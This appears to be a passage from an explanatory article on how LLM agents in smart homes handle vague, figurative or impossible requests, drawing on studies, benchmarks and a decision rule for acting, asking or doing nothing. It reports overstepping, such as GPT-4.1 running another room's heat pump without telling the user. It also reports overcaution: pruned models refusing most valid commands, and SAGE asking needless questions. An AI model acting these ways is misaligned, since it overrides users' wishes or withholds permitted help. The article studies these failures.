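The clarifying stage asks the user a question only if the model finds no relevant device. King and colleagues illustrate it with "I'm tired" in a home with only lights. The system asks for more information, and if the user replies "I need help waking up", it chooses the lights. If the user says they want coffee instead, the system declines. Without this stage, the model turned on a light "to help you get ready for your coffee".

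In the home with a coffee pot, however, Sasha connects tiredness with coffee and goes ahead, though most people who say "I'm tired" at eleven at night want to go to bed. The check can establish that a device fits one reading of the sentence, but it doesn't test for a second one. This is a serious limitation for figurative requests, because a request that mentions a volcano could pass the check by matching an oven.

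The stages reduced the errors they targeted. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.95. False positives fell from 16% to about 1% of commands, while false negatives rose from none to 4%. GPT-3.5's accuracy improved by a similar amount, to 0.81. Most of the gain came from asking the model whether anything was relevant before asking it for a plan. Relevance rose by only 0.01 for GPT-4 and 0.02 for GPT-3.5, so the system was still including unnecessary devices.

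The team measured these gains on the same 40 commands and three homes that had revealed the problem, which probably makes the design look better than it is. They also didn't ask raters to judge the new plans. Still, the direction of the change is believable, because a system that checks for a suitable device refuses more often, and a few of those refusals will be mistakes.

### Seven people in a test home

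Seven people gave new commands during sessions of 30 to 45 minutes each in a laboratory fitted out as a home. The laboratory had lights, curtains, a coffee pot, a kettle, a fan, a television, a music player and a mock cleaning robot that only lit up. The participants acted out coming home, a morning routine and a party, then made up their own scenes. They could say whatever they liked, and a researcher typed in what they said.

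Participants gave 198 commands and needed about three to reach each goal. Sasha rejected about 6% of the commands, and participants used the feedback stage 27 times per hundred commands. The team counted every rejection as an error, including that of "Goodbye, Sasha". The scene was about leaving home, so the phrase may well have been a request to turn things off, but in an ordinary kitchen it may only be a goodbye.

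Sasha handled loosely worded goals well. When one participant said his parents were coming to visit, it chose warm lights, jazz and coffee, turned off the television, opened the curtains and started the cleaning robot. He said it had thought of everything. Another participant asked for a reading lamp in "a cooler tone", a common way of describing whiter, bluer light, and Sasha made the lamp deep blue. When she said that was too cool, Sasha changed it to deep red, and after her next complaint, to pink. The model interpreted the metaphor well enough to pick the right end of the colour range, but it changed the colour too much.

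When a third participant said "My friend threw up in the kitchen", Sasha turned up the light and sent in the cleaning robot. The participant first thought this was a good idea, then realized that a real robot vacuum would spread the mess. The name "cleaning robot" had implied abilities the device didn't have.

Participants also wanted different results from the same words. When one participant left the house, Sasha turned off everything except the robot, which it left running, and the participant worried that the robot might malfunction. Another participant left for work and was pleased that the robot had started. Sasha did not store either preference long term.

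The study was small, and the home had no lock, oven, heating or other device that could do much harm. It shows that people could get what they wanted by correcting an agent when a wrong first guess did nothing worse than turn a lamp blue.

### Looking up the person and the house

The SAGE prototype from Rivkin and colleagues addresses two of Sasha's weaknesses by looking things up before it acts. The LLM chooses each step, so the order can differ between requests.

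One tool answers questions about the user's preferences. It stores past commands and, when a new request arrives, retrieves those closest in meaning. It also summarizes each day's interactions and combines the summaries into a general profile. Other tools read the current state of a device, retrieve instructions for operating it and send it commands. An agent with these tools could find that the room is already at 22°C and that the user likes 23°C, and then choose a target above 22°C.

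In a demonstration, a user told SAGE, "Put on the game by the dresser". SAGE searched its memory for the user's favourite team, found nothing and asked the user. It then looked up the television schedule and used photographs of each device in place to identify the television by the dresser. Photographs could also help with whimsical descriptions, since people often refer to things at home by how they look or where they are.

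Rivkin and colleagues tested SAGE on 50 tasks, some involving preferences, vague wording or several instructions at once. With GPT-4, it succeeded on about 75%, compared with about 30% for simpler LLM systems. One of these was a version of Sasha without the clarifying and feedback stages, because the automated test had no human to answer questions. The simpler systems also lacked the stored preferences and photographs that some tasks required, so the comparison is better evidence that this information helps than that SAGE reasons better.

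The researchers ran every task three times and analysed only the tasks that SAGE failed each time. With GPT-4, it failed three tasks every time, two of them because it misunderstood a vague command. But a 75% success rate means that around 37 of the 150 runs failed, and those three tasks account for only nine. Most failures therefore happened on tasks that SAGE completed at other times, even though the researchers had set the model to be as predictable as possible.

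Having the question tool also made the agent overcautious, and it asked the user for things it could have looked up. The team adjusted the prompt to discourage this and described finding the right balance as an open problem.

### Commands that grow shorter

Psychologists have observed since the 1960s that when two people keep referring to the same object in conversation, they start with a full description and settle on a brief label. A family might do the same with its assistant, until "do the thing with the lamp" needs no further explanation.

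*PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process with 1,780 dialogues set in a virtual home with nine rooms and 12 types of device. Each dialogue contains four commands, each less explicit than the last. The table shows the share of commands that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, carried out correctly in households where three people had different preferences.

| Level | What the command leaves out | Example | Without history | With history |
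| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | "Turn on the bedroom air conditioner and set the temperature to 26 degrees" | 56% | 93% |
| 2 | The room | "Can you set the air conditioner to 26 degrees" | 5% | 93% |
| 3 | The room, the action and the settings | "Can you do something with the air conditioner before I sleep?" | 1% | 76% |
| 4 | Everything but the device | "Could you take care of it for me tonight?", after a mention of the air conditioner | 1% | 56% |

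The collapse without history isn't surprising, since a human who had just walked into the house couldn't know which of several air conditioners "it" was or what taking care of it meant. The column with history is the better test, because the software retrieved the three past commands most similar to each new one and what the assistant had done in response. Even so, GPT-4o got almost half of the shortest commands wrong. It did slightly worse, at 51%, when a single person's preferences changed with conditions in the home.

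Shan and colleagues examined 100 errors made by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with access to the user's history. In 38 cases the model did not use the relevant history, and in 39 it left out the room or chose the wrong one. Some of the errors would hardly matter at home. In one, the user had previously turned on the air conditioning at 7:13, and the model's choice of 7:00 counted as an error.

The same team retested Sasha and SAGE with that small model, after adding a memory to Sasha and removing some of SAGE's tools. On the shortest commands in three-person households, Sasha got 43% right and SAGE got 4%. Sasha did worse, at 23%, on commands that left out just the room, apparently because it often failed to consult its memory when a command looked nearly complete. These results are weak evidence of how either system would perform with a strong model, but they show that an agent can have the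 right memory and fail to use it.

GPT-4o wrote the commands, and software assigned the simulated people their preferences. The researchers checked samples for naturalness, but privacy concerns kept them from collecting large amounts of real speech from homes. The commands also always name the device, whereas a family's private phrase, such as "castle mode", may contain no ordinary word for any device, so memory has to supply the whole meaning. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) criticizes earlier smart-home systems for treating memory only as additional context, and *SMH-Bench* (2026) notes that two earlier tests of home agents, HomeBench and SimuHome, didn't cover personal memory.

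### Teaching an assistant a phrase

An agent can learn what a phrase means more directly by asking the person who used it. In 2020 Amazon announced that customers would be able to teach Alexa this way, starting with smart-home devices. Amazon's *New Alexa features* gives the example of a customer who asks for the living-room light in "study mode". Alexa answers, "I don't know what study mode is. Can you teach me?" The customer says they usually study with the light at 50% brightness. Alexa then carries out the request and stores the definition.

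Ping, Niu and colleagues (2020) describe the system behind this in *Interactive Teaching for Conversational AI*. One model finds the part of the request that the assistant can't interpret. It must also detect when there is nothing to teach, as when someone says "set the lights to, never mind" or asks for a light at "fifty degrees", which is probably a slip or a misheard word. A second model extracts the definition from the customer's answer, which may be rambling, and a third selects whether to ask again, carry out the request or give up. If the answer has no usable definition, Alexa asks a simpler question, such as whether the customer can give a brightness or a colour.

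Asking a simpler question would suit pretend play well. A child who asks a lamp for "dragon mode" and explains that it is "when the dragon eats everybody" hasn't defined a setting, but the simpler question might get the answer "red", which the agent could use for dragon mode without guessing.

On Amazon's test data, the model that finds unknown phrases scored about 89 on F1, and the model that extracts definitions scored about 96. The phrase-finding score fell to 55 on public data when the model had seen no personal phrases in training. Crowd workers wrote Amazon's data set, including some deliberately uncooperative answers. Ping and colleagues scored each model separately and gave no figure for complete teaching sessions in homes.

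Amazon's teaching feature started when the assistant had low confidence in its interpretation of a phrase. An LLM agent would probably choose a plausible brightness for "study mode" without asking, so the family would get a reasonable guess instead of its own definition. An agent can avoid this by checking for a stored meaning of any unusual phrase and asking if there isn't one.

### When one person's phrase reaches another

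Alexa applies what a customer teaches it to other rooms and phrasings. According to Amazon, a "study mode" taught in the living room also works in the office, and a customer who has taught Alexa to turn on a light for "It's dark in here" can get the same result with "I can't see anything here". This saves customers from teaching each variation separately, but a child playing hide-and-seek in the dark might shout "I can't see anything here" and want the lights to stay off.

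A definition taught by one person can also be applied to another person's request. Amazon's *AI advances make Alexa more natural, conversational, and useful* (2020) explains that Alexa stores definitions only for the customer's account, and families often share an account. Its example is "Rohit's reading mode", which sets the light to 40% brightness. The name shows whose preference it is. If Rohit had taught Alexa "reading mode" without his name, a grandmother who needs a much brighter light could ask for it and get 40%.

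SAGE keeps a separate memory and profile for each user and identifies people by voice. That protects the grandmother, but each family member would have to set up a shared phrase like "castle mode" separately. If SAGE mistook one person's voice for another's, it would also use the wrong person's preferences.

Research on agents with several users, though not in homes, suggests that the problem is common and unsolved. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies "unintentional cross-user contamination", in which something that holds for one user affects another without anyone tampering with the system. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in group conversations, including terms that are ambiguous between speakers, and calls multi-user memory "far from solved".

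*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that agents benefited from sharing experience across users, especially when a user had no relevant experience of their own, but that they had to apply it under that user's own requirements. Giving agents wider access to other people's preferences didn't necessarily help. In a home, a possible compromise is for the family to share the knowledge that "reading mode" concerns the lamp, while each person keeps their own brightness. Even one person's preferences can conflict. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) gives the example of a user who may value quietness over temperature.

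When the wrong person uses a household phrase, the result is annoying if the phrase controls a lamp or thermostat, but it can be more serious if it controls a lock. Suppose a family has a dog called Dragon, and the father teaches the agent that "let the dragon out" means unlocking the back door. His four-year-old then says it during a game about a dragon in a cave. The agent has stored a clear and correct definition of the phrase, so it has more reason to unlock the door than if it had never heard the phrase. To avoid the mistake, it would have to remember who may use the phrase as well as what it means.

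## When no device in the home fits the request

A family can teach an agent "castle mode" because some device in the home can do what they mean by it, but no household device can make it snow in the living room. Asking for snow is a joke of the same kind as "turn off the moon", but an agent that takes it as an order has to respond somehow. It can say that the home can't do it, send a command that the software will reject because the device doesn't exist, or operate a real device that has some connection with snow.

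Operating a real device that the speaker didn't want is a substitution error, and it is the main physical risk in such requests. An agent asked to make it snow might turn on white lights, a fan, a humidifier or the air conditioner. The lights are harmless, but the air conditioner could make the home too cold in January, especially if nobody turns it off after the game. An agent asked to "turn the kitchen into a volcano" might turn on anything from a red light strip to the oven.

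Raters in King and colleagues' study of Sasha liked plans with substitution errors least, but the study was designed to test plans rather than refusals. Two later benchmarks, HomeBench and SimuHome, deliberately include requests that the home can't fulfil.

### Commands for devices that aren't there

In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) created 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions for them. They wrote the device commands first, then had GPT-3.5 turn each one into a colloquial sentence. For valid instructions, they listed the commands that the devices could carry out. For invalid ones, they used rules to find devices that a room lacked, or functions that a device lacked, and wrote the commands that would have operated them. For example, "Pause the media player in the living room" is invalid if the living room has no media player. The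 only correct answer to an invalid instruction is the code `error_input`.

For many of these impossible requests, the home has a related device that an agent might wrongly use instead. A virtual living room is furnished with either an air conditioner or both a heater and a fan, and with either a humidifier or a dehumidifier. An agent that can't find a dehumidifier and runs the humidifier instead makes the room damper.

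The paper's opening illustration shows a more dangerous substitution, in which a model turns on an oven because the air conditioner can't heat. This example is not a test result. The benchmark's 15 device types include a garage door and a water heater, but no oven or door lock.

Li and colleagues sorted the instructions into five categories and tested 13 models, first with only a description of the home and its commands, then with four worked examples added to the prompt. An instruction counts as a success only if the model gets every part of it right.

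| Category | Number in the test | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | o3-mini, four examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One device, valid | 6,187 | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| One device, invalid | 6,765 | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Several devices, all valid | 245 | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| Several devices, all invalid | 97 | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| Several devices, some valid and some not | 4,072 | 2% | 23% | 38% |

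GPT-4o probably did better than its 0% success rate suggests. The scoring requires one `error_input` for each impossible part of an instruction, but the prompt without examples doesn't explain this. The 97 wholly invalid instructions involve 2.3 devices on average. A model that answered each of them with a single `error_input`, which a person would accept as a refusal, would have a success rate of 0% and an F1 score of about 61. GPT-4o's F1 score was 55, so it was often at least partly right. The worked examples may have helped mainly by showing the format, since they included a mixed instruction whose answer repeats the code for each impossible part. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, also had a 0% success rate without examples, but the unexplained format doesn't account for its result. Its F1 score was also 0, so it didn't correctly refuse any part of any of the 97 instructions.

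Even with examples, GPT-4o failed on 37 of the 97. Li and colleagues attribute all of these failures to the model overlooking what the home did or didn't contain. In their example, a user asks to switch the air purifier in the storage room to strong mode. The room has no air purifier, but the model outputs a command to set it to high.

In a real home, a command to a device that isn't there would do nothing, but a command to a different device would work and could do harm. HomeBench scores both as the same failure and doesn't count them separately. GPT-4o's 37 failures therefore mean that it operated the wrong device at most 37 times, and possibly far fewer.

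The scoring also treats every substitute as wrong. If someone asks for the heater in a room that has only an air conditioner, they may be happy for the agent to use the air conditioner's heating mode, if it has one. In that case, returning `error_input` would be a missed action.

### Newer models, and the trouble with refusing everything

More recent models do better on wholly invalid instructions. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several on two HomeBench categories of multi-device instructions, one in which every part is valid and one in which every part is invalid. The comparison did not include models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

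| Model | All valid | All invalid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training for the task | 76% | 85% |

The best models scored 85%, getting 15 of the 97 instructions wrong. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as GLM-5.3 on impossible instructions but carried out only a ninth of the possible ones. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on the impossible ones, so a refusal score means little without the score on requests that the home can fulfil.

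Researchers at Amazon's Alexa division found an extreme form of this in models they had *pruned* by removing parts of the network so that it needed fewer computing resources. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B refused HomeBench instructions that it could have carried out. The full model refused 7.7% of them. With half the model removed by a method called FLAP, it refused 80.8%, even after retraining. The same pruned model withheld action on 99.9% of impossible requests, so testing it only on those would make its judgment look excellent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusal is the easier output because a valid command needs the right device, operation and value.

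Li and colleagues tried to shorten the model's prompt by including only the rooms that seemed relevant to each instruction. The search often picked the wrong rooms, and for about three-quarters of single-device instructions it retrieved nothing useful about the device's state. The model did worse on valid instructions and better on invalid ones because its prompt left out the devices it would have operated.

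A household that runs a small model on its own hardware could have an agent that never turns on the oven when someone asks for a volcano, but also never turns on the hall light when asked. The family would notice the problem with the light within minutes and would probably switch to a model that acts more readily. It would be harder to notice when that model used an unsuitable device in place of one the home doesn't have.

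### When nobody has named a device

HomeBench's instructions name the device they want. A figurative request usually doesn't, and in this respect SimuHome's indirect requests are closer to it.

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which devices change a room's temperature, light, humidity and air quality over time. For example, if an agent turns on an air conditioner, the room cools gradually. The agent must use tools to look up rooms, devices and readings. The benchmark has 600 test cases in 12 categories of 50, covering questions, direct commands, indirect requests and scheduling. Each kind of request has a feasible and an infeasible version.

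In a feasible indirect request, the user might say that the living room feels too sticky. The agent should work out that the user wants lower humidity, check which devices the room has, and turn on a dehumidifier. The simulator then checks that the humidity fell. It also checks that the agent looked up the room's devices first, so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

In the infeasible version, the device that would help is missing or already at its limit. One example is the simile "The living room feels like a sauna", said when every cooling device is already on its highest setting. The agent passes if it recognizes that it can't help and explains why. A language model judges the explanation, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

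| Model | Indirect, feasible | Indirect, infeasible | Direct command, feasible | Direct command, infeasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 50% | 86% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 56% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 54% | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 28% | 64% | 76% |

GPT-5.1 correctly handled 92% of direct commands for a device that didn't exist, but only 50% of indirect requests that the home couldn't fulfil. The other models in the table also did worse on the indirect requests, though the gap is smaller for the two Gemini models. With 50 cases per cell, differences of a few points aren't meaningful, but GPT-5.1's 42-point gap is far too large to be chance.

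A likely reason is that a direct command names the device to look for. If the user asks for the humidifier in the living room and the list has no humidifier, the agent can stop. "It's so chilly in the office" names no device, so the agent has no reason to stop when it finds no heat pump, and almost anything that produces warmth can look like an answer. The comparison is imperfect because some of the indirect requests fail when the devices exist but can't do any more. If this explanation is right, whimsical requests should be harder still, since a volcano, for example, is connected with heat, light, colour, smoke and noise.

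### Noticing the problem and acting anyway

Seo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 failed 28 of the 50 infeasible indirect requests. In five cases it didn't notice that the request was impossible. In the other 23 it noticed, but it operated other devices or ignored the request instead of explaining the difficulty.

In one case, a user wanted the kitchen warmer, but it had no heat pump, so GPT-4.1 ran the one in the living room. This was a reasonable way to try to help, since it might warm the kitchen a little with the door open. But the user hadn't asked for a warmer living room, and the agent didn't tell them that the kitchen had no heat pump. Other people in the living room wouldn't have known why it was getting hot.

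The same habit could be dangerous with other devices. An agent that looks for any source of heat when the kitchen is cold could turn on the oven. SimuHome can't show how often that would happen, because its 17 device types don't include an oven or a lock.

GPT-4.1 also failed 28 of the 50 feasible indirect requests, but it misunderstood what the user wanted in only three of them. In 20 others, it operated the wrong device, gave a device the wrong command or skipped a necessary step. Some of the low score came from the test's timing. GPT-4.1 tended to fade lights over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked the brightness before the fade had finished. When Seo and colleagues allowed a three-second delay, its success rate rose from 44% to 62%. Most people would consider a gentle fade at least as good as an abrupt change.

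A newer benchmark built on the same simulator suggests that indirect requests remain difficult. In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models spoken requests with a view of the room and its sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on indirect requests, achieving the goal in 61% of feasible and infeasible cases combined. This score doesn't show whether models have improved since SimuHome, because the agent also had to understand speech and sometimes identify the speaker.

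Agents repeatedly picked devices in the wrong room here too. When someone referred to "my room", agents that failed often hadn't looked up who was speaking. Most of them then either declared that no device matched or chose one in the room where the person was standing. In one recorded scene, a son wants less humidity in his room, which has no device that can lower it. The correct response is to tell him so and leave the devices in the visible room alone. If a child called the bedroom "my dungeon" and asked for it to be darker, the agent would face the same problem and also have to interpret a metaphor.

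### What questions and training changed

One remedy is to let the agent ask the user for clarification. Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for asking the user questions, encouraged it to use the tool when uncertain, and had a second model play a user who knew the goal. On feasible indirect requests, success rose from 44% to 50%, or three more cases out of 50. In a separate test, the simulated user told the agent when it had failed and asked it to try again, and success reached 54%.

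The small gain from asking questions doesn't prove that questions are useless. GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 10 of the 28 cases it had failed, apparently because it didn't detect its own uncertainty. Some of the other failures, such as fading a lamp too slowly, had nothing to do with what the user meant, so the user's answers couldn't have prevented them. The researchers also didn't run the test on infeasible requests, so it doesn't show whether a question would have kept the living-room heat pump off.

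More reasoning helped, but it took time. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it acts, had much the best score on feasible indirect requests.

| Average time per indirect request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible | 24 seconds | 58 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Infeasible | 20 seconds | 49 seconds | 100 seconds |

Someone who is cold can walk to the thermostat in less than 109 seconds. The delay is a bigger problem in a game, because a child who asks for a volcano may be playing pirates by the time a device responds, and an adult who has walked in meanwhile will see it change for no apparent reason. These times come from 2025 models reached over the internet, and newer ones may be faster. An agent also doesn't need this much reasoning for every request, since GPT-4.1 took only nine seconds to handle a direct command for a missing device.

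Training on examples of good behaviour also helps, more with refusals than with complicated plans. Seo and colleagues trained two smaller models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-32B, on 204 cases that GPT-5.1 had solved. Success on questions about missing devices rose by 26 points for Gemma and 22 for Qwen. On feasible requests to schedule devices, the changes ranged from a fall of four points to a rise of eight. The researchers' explanation is that a model can learn refusals by imitation because they follow one pattern, in which the agent checks the home, finds the obstacle and tells the user. Scheduling requires new calculations each time, such as when the washing machine will finish and how long the dryer needs, and a model can't copy those from an earlier case.

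The training helped much less with indirect requests that the home couldn't fulfil. Gemma improved by eight points and Qwen by two, and both still failed more than two-thirds of them. The pattern is harder to copy here because the agent has to work out which devices could have helped before it can conclude that the home has none of them. A larger training set might help more. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on almost 139,000 HomeBench instructions, it outperformed, in all five categories, GPT-4o given examples. But those instructions all name their devices.

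### From honest mistakes to jokes

Every request in HomeBench and SimuHome is sincere. HomeBench supposes that users give invalid instructions because they misspoke or were drunk, and the users in SimuHome either feel uncomfortable or are mistaken about which devices they own. Neither benchmark includes a user who asks for something they know can't happen, such as snow in the living room.

An agent that has learned from such benchmarks to refuse impossible requests would respond safely to "make it snow" but would probably disappoint the child, who might have enjoyed white lights or a spoken description of a blizzard. HomeBench accepts only `error_input` for an impossible instruction, so it would penalize white lights as much as an open garage door. A useful test of playful requests would have to distinguish welcome substitutes from harmless but pointless ones, and both from dangerous ones.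 It would also need to include a device that can do harm, such as an oven. *SCENIC* (2026) takes a step toward such a test by extending HomeBench's five categories, on the grounds that difficulty also depends on how people express what they want.

The benchmarks' success rates don't apply to jokes, which could be easier or harder to handle. A model may more easily recognize that a kitchen can't become a volcano than that the office lacks a heat pump, because only the second requires checking a device list. But GPT-4.1 usually noticed that an indirect request was impossible and still failed to respond properly, so recognizing the joke may not be enough.

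In *SMH-Bench*, agents are told in the prompt not to invent devices, and to tell the user and stop if a search finds no matching device. This rule works when someone asks for the air purifier in a storage room that doesn't have one. It works much less well for "turn the kitchen into a volcano", because the oven could count as a match. The oven could also pass Sasha's check for a relevant device.

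## Deciding whether to act, ask or leave the device alone

When a child asks for a volcano, an agent could use the oven to make the kitchen hot. It has reason to leave the oven off because the child probably doesn't want it on and heating it by mistake could be dangerous. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) combines such considerations into a rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing.

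Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, used the example of LookOut, an email add-on. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on the result, it prepared an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. A household agent has the same options when someone says "it's the Arctic in here".

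### The value of each option

Horvitz gave a utility, meaning a number for how good an outcome is, to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. The expected utility of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The system should pick whichever option has the highest expected utility. A simplified version needs only four quantities:

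- *p* is the probability that the speaker wants the action.
- *B* is the benefit of the action if they want it.
- *H* is the harm of the action if they don't.
- *c* is the cost of asking, such as the annoyance of having to answer.

B and H measure the difference from leaving the device alone, so doing nothing has a value of 0. Acting brings the benefit B with probability p and the harm H with probability 1 − p. Asking brings the benefit just as often, because a speaker who wants the action will say yes. It also avoids the harm, but it always reduces the value by c.

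- **Act:** pB − (1 − p)H
- **Ask:** pB − c
- **Do nothing:** 0

Comparing the options in pairs gives three conditions:

- Acting beats doing nothing when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to p > H ÷ (B + H).
- Asking beats doing nothing when pB > c, or p > c ÷ B.
- Acting beats asking when (1 − p)H < c, or p > 1 − c ÷ H.

The last condition doesn't contain B because a speaker who wants the door open gets it open whether or not the agent asks first. Asking helps only by preventing harm, so the speaker's delight at the result, however great, is no reason to skip the question.

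Asking is therefore the best option when p lies between c ÷ B and 1 − c ÷ H. Horvitz also arrives at two thresholds, although he allows the penalty for asking to be larger when the user doesn't want the action. If c is greater than BH ÷ (B + H), as happens with devices that do almost no harm, the range disappears and the agent should never ask. With B = 1, c = 0.2 and H = 0.1, the agent should act whenever p is above 0.09.

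### Four decisions in one household

The household with the colour strip, thermostat and front-door lock illustrates the rule. Let B = 1 and c = 0.2 throughout, so five needless questions cancel out one success. The values of p and H are invented, and another family might choose different ones.

| Request and proposed action | p | H | Act | Ask | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
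| "Turn the kitchen into a volcano": turn the strip red | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Act |
| "It's the Arctic in here": turn up the heating | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Ask |
| "Open the castle gates", when a parent is probably outside: unlock the door | 0.8 | 50 | −9.2 | 0.6 | Ask |
| "Open the castle gates", in the middle of a game: unlock the door | 0.1 | 50 | −44.9 | −0.1 | Do nothing |

The agent is equally sure of the first three actions, but it should carry out only one of them without asking. It should ask about the red light when p is between 0.2 and 0.6, about the heating when p is between 0.2 and 0.9, and about the lock when p is between 0.2 and 0.996. The agent should therefore not use a single confidence threshold for the whole house. If it acted only above 0.9, it would ask unnecessarily about the red light when p is between 0.6 and 0.9, and it would unlock the door at p = 0.95, where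 the expected value of doing so is −1.55.

In the last row, "do nothing" refers only to the lock. The agent can still play along, perhaps by announcing that the drawbridge is stuck. Asking whether to unlock the door scores only slightly worse, at −0.1, but it interrupts the game and gives the child a chance to say yes.

The formula gives the value of a confirmation, but a clarification can be worth more because it can serve several interpretations of the request. Suppose the 20% of cases in which nobody wants heating are all pretend polar expeditions, and the explorers want ice-blue lights as much as a cold adult wants warmth. Asking "Are you cold, or are we exploring?" is then worth 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for "Shall I turn up the heating?" But a clarification also takes more effort to answer, and if that doubled c to 0.4, the advantage would disappear.

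### When the answer is wrong

So far the numbers assume that the agent always gets a correct answer. In practice the speaker may say yes absent-mindedly or while still playing, and speech recognition may mistake some other sound for a yes. Let *e* be the probability that the agent receives a yes when the speaker doesn't want the action. The value of asking becomes:

pB − c − (1 − p)eH

If e = 0.1, asking about the lock at p = 0.8 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.1 × 50) = −0.4. Acting without asking is still much worse, at −9.2, so leaving the door locked is now the best option. Asking about the heating is still worth 0.56, because a mistaken yes there does so little harm.

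A yes isn't enough to justify unlocking the door, even though the agent was already fairly sure. It raises the probability that the speaker wants the door unlocked from 0.8 to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.976. But with H = 50, unlocking is better than doing nothing only above 50 ÷ 51, or about 0.980. For the question to be worthwhile, e would have to be below 0.06, or the agent would need stronger evidence than a spoken yes, such as a PIN.

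The error rate also depends on who answers. A child who says yes to everything during a game has an e of 1, so asking is as dangerous as acting and adds an interruption. If nobody answers, the agent has no new evidence and should keep the door locked. LookOut did something similar with appointments. When a busy user ignored its question, it waited, apologized and disappeared.

Frequent questions can raise e. OpenAI (2025), in the *Model Spec*, its published guidance on how its models should behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions may teach them to confirm everything automatically. Besides annoying the family, a stream of questions about lamps that raised e from 0.05 to 0.1 would reduce the value of asking about the lock from 0.1 to −0.4.

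### Where the numbers can mislead

The hardest quantity to obtain is p. LookOut's classifier produced a probability for one well-defined goal, and its users could set the thresholds for asking and acting. With an LLM agent, a developer can prompt for a probability or use the probabilities that the model assigns to different answers. Neither method guarantees *calibrated* probabilities, where speakers want 80% of the actions that the agent rates at 0.8.

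Poor calibration matters much more for a lock than for a lamp. If the agent gives the red light a probability of 0.8 and the true figure is 0.6, acting is worth 0.4, the same as asking, so the family loses nothing. If it gives unlocking a probability of 0.999 and the true figure is 0.95, it unlocks the door without asking. That is worth −1.55 on average, whereas a question with a reliable answer would have been worth 0.75. The miscalibration would also be hard to detect, because a calibrated agent makes one mistake in 250 cases at the lock's threshold of 0.996, and few families would make enough lock requests to check.

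H also has to include harm to people who didn't speak. Suppose the person who mentions the Arctic really is cold, but more heating would make someone with a fever in the next room worse off by 1.5. Even at p = 1, turning up the heating is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Asking the speaker wouldn't fix this, because they would truthfully say they want more heating. The agent would have to ask the other person, follow a rule about that room or suggest that the speaker put on a jumper.

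Delay can also do harm. "The dragon is burning our dinner!" is probably part of a game, but the speaker might have seen smoke. Turning the oven off unnecessarily would spoil a cake, while leaving it on could let a fire spread. Let p = 0.3, B = 20 and H = 1, and suppose that waiting for an answer reduces the benefit to 15. Acting is worth 6 − 0.7 = 5.3 and asking is worth 4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3, so the agent should turn the oven off at once even though the request is probably a joke. The size of B matters here because waiting for an answer loses part of the benefit.

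Urgency also changes the result for the lock. If somebody is stuck outside in the snow and B is 20, asking at p = 0.8 is worth 14.8 even with e = 0.1. The earlier conclusion that a spoken yes isn't enough therefore holds only when waiting outside is a minor inconvenience. Horvitz also says the threshold for action should fall when a user is rushed and rise when the user is concentrating on something else, since an unwanted action is then more disruptive.

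The harm a mistake does depends partly on how easily someone can reverse it. The agent can turn a lamp off again in a second. It can also relock a door, but by then a small child may have walked out. An oven is somewhere in between, since switching it off doesn't rescue a plastic tray stored inside. OpenAI tells its models to prefer reversible actions, especially those the assistant can reverse without the user's help.

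An agent can sometimes take a smaller action instead of acting fully or asking. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is uncertain. For the Arctic remark, the agent could raise the temperature by one degree for half an hour and tell the user. If that lowered B to 0.9 and H to 0.5, acting at p = 0.8 would be worth 0.62, slightly more than asking about a larger change. The lock has no equivalent smaller action, because unlocking a door for only half a minute still unlocks it fully.

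### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A model's probabilities may be poorly calibrated, so a developer might prefer to set the threshold from the model's record on past requests. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method for doing this, turns the model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

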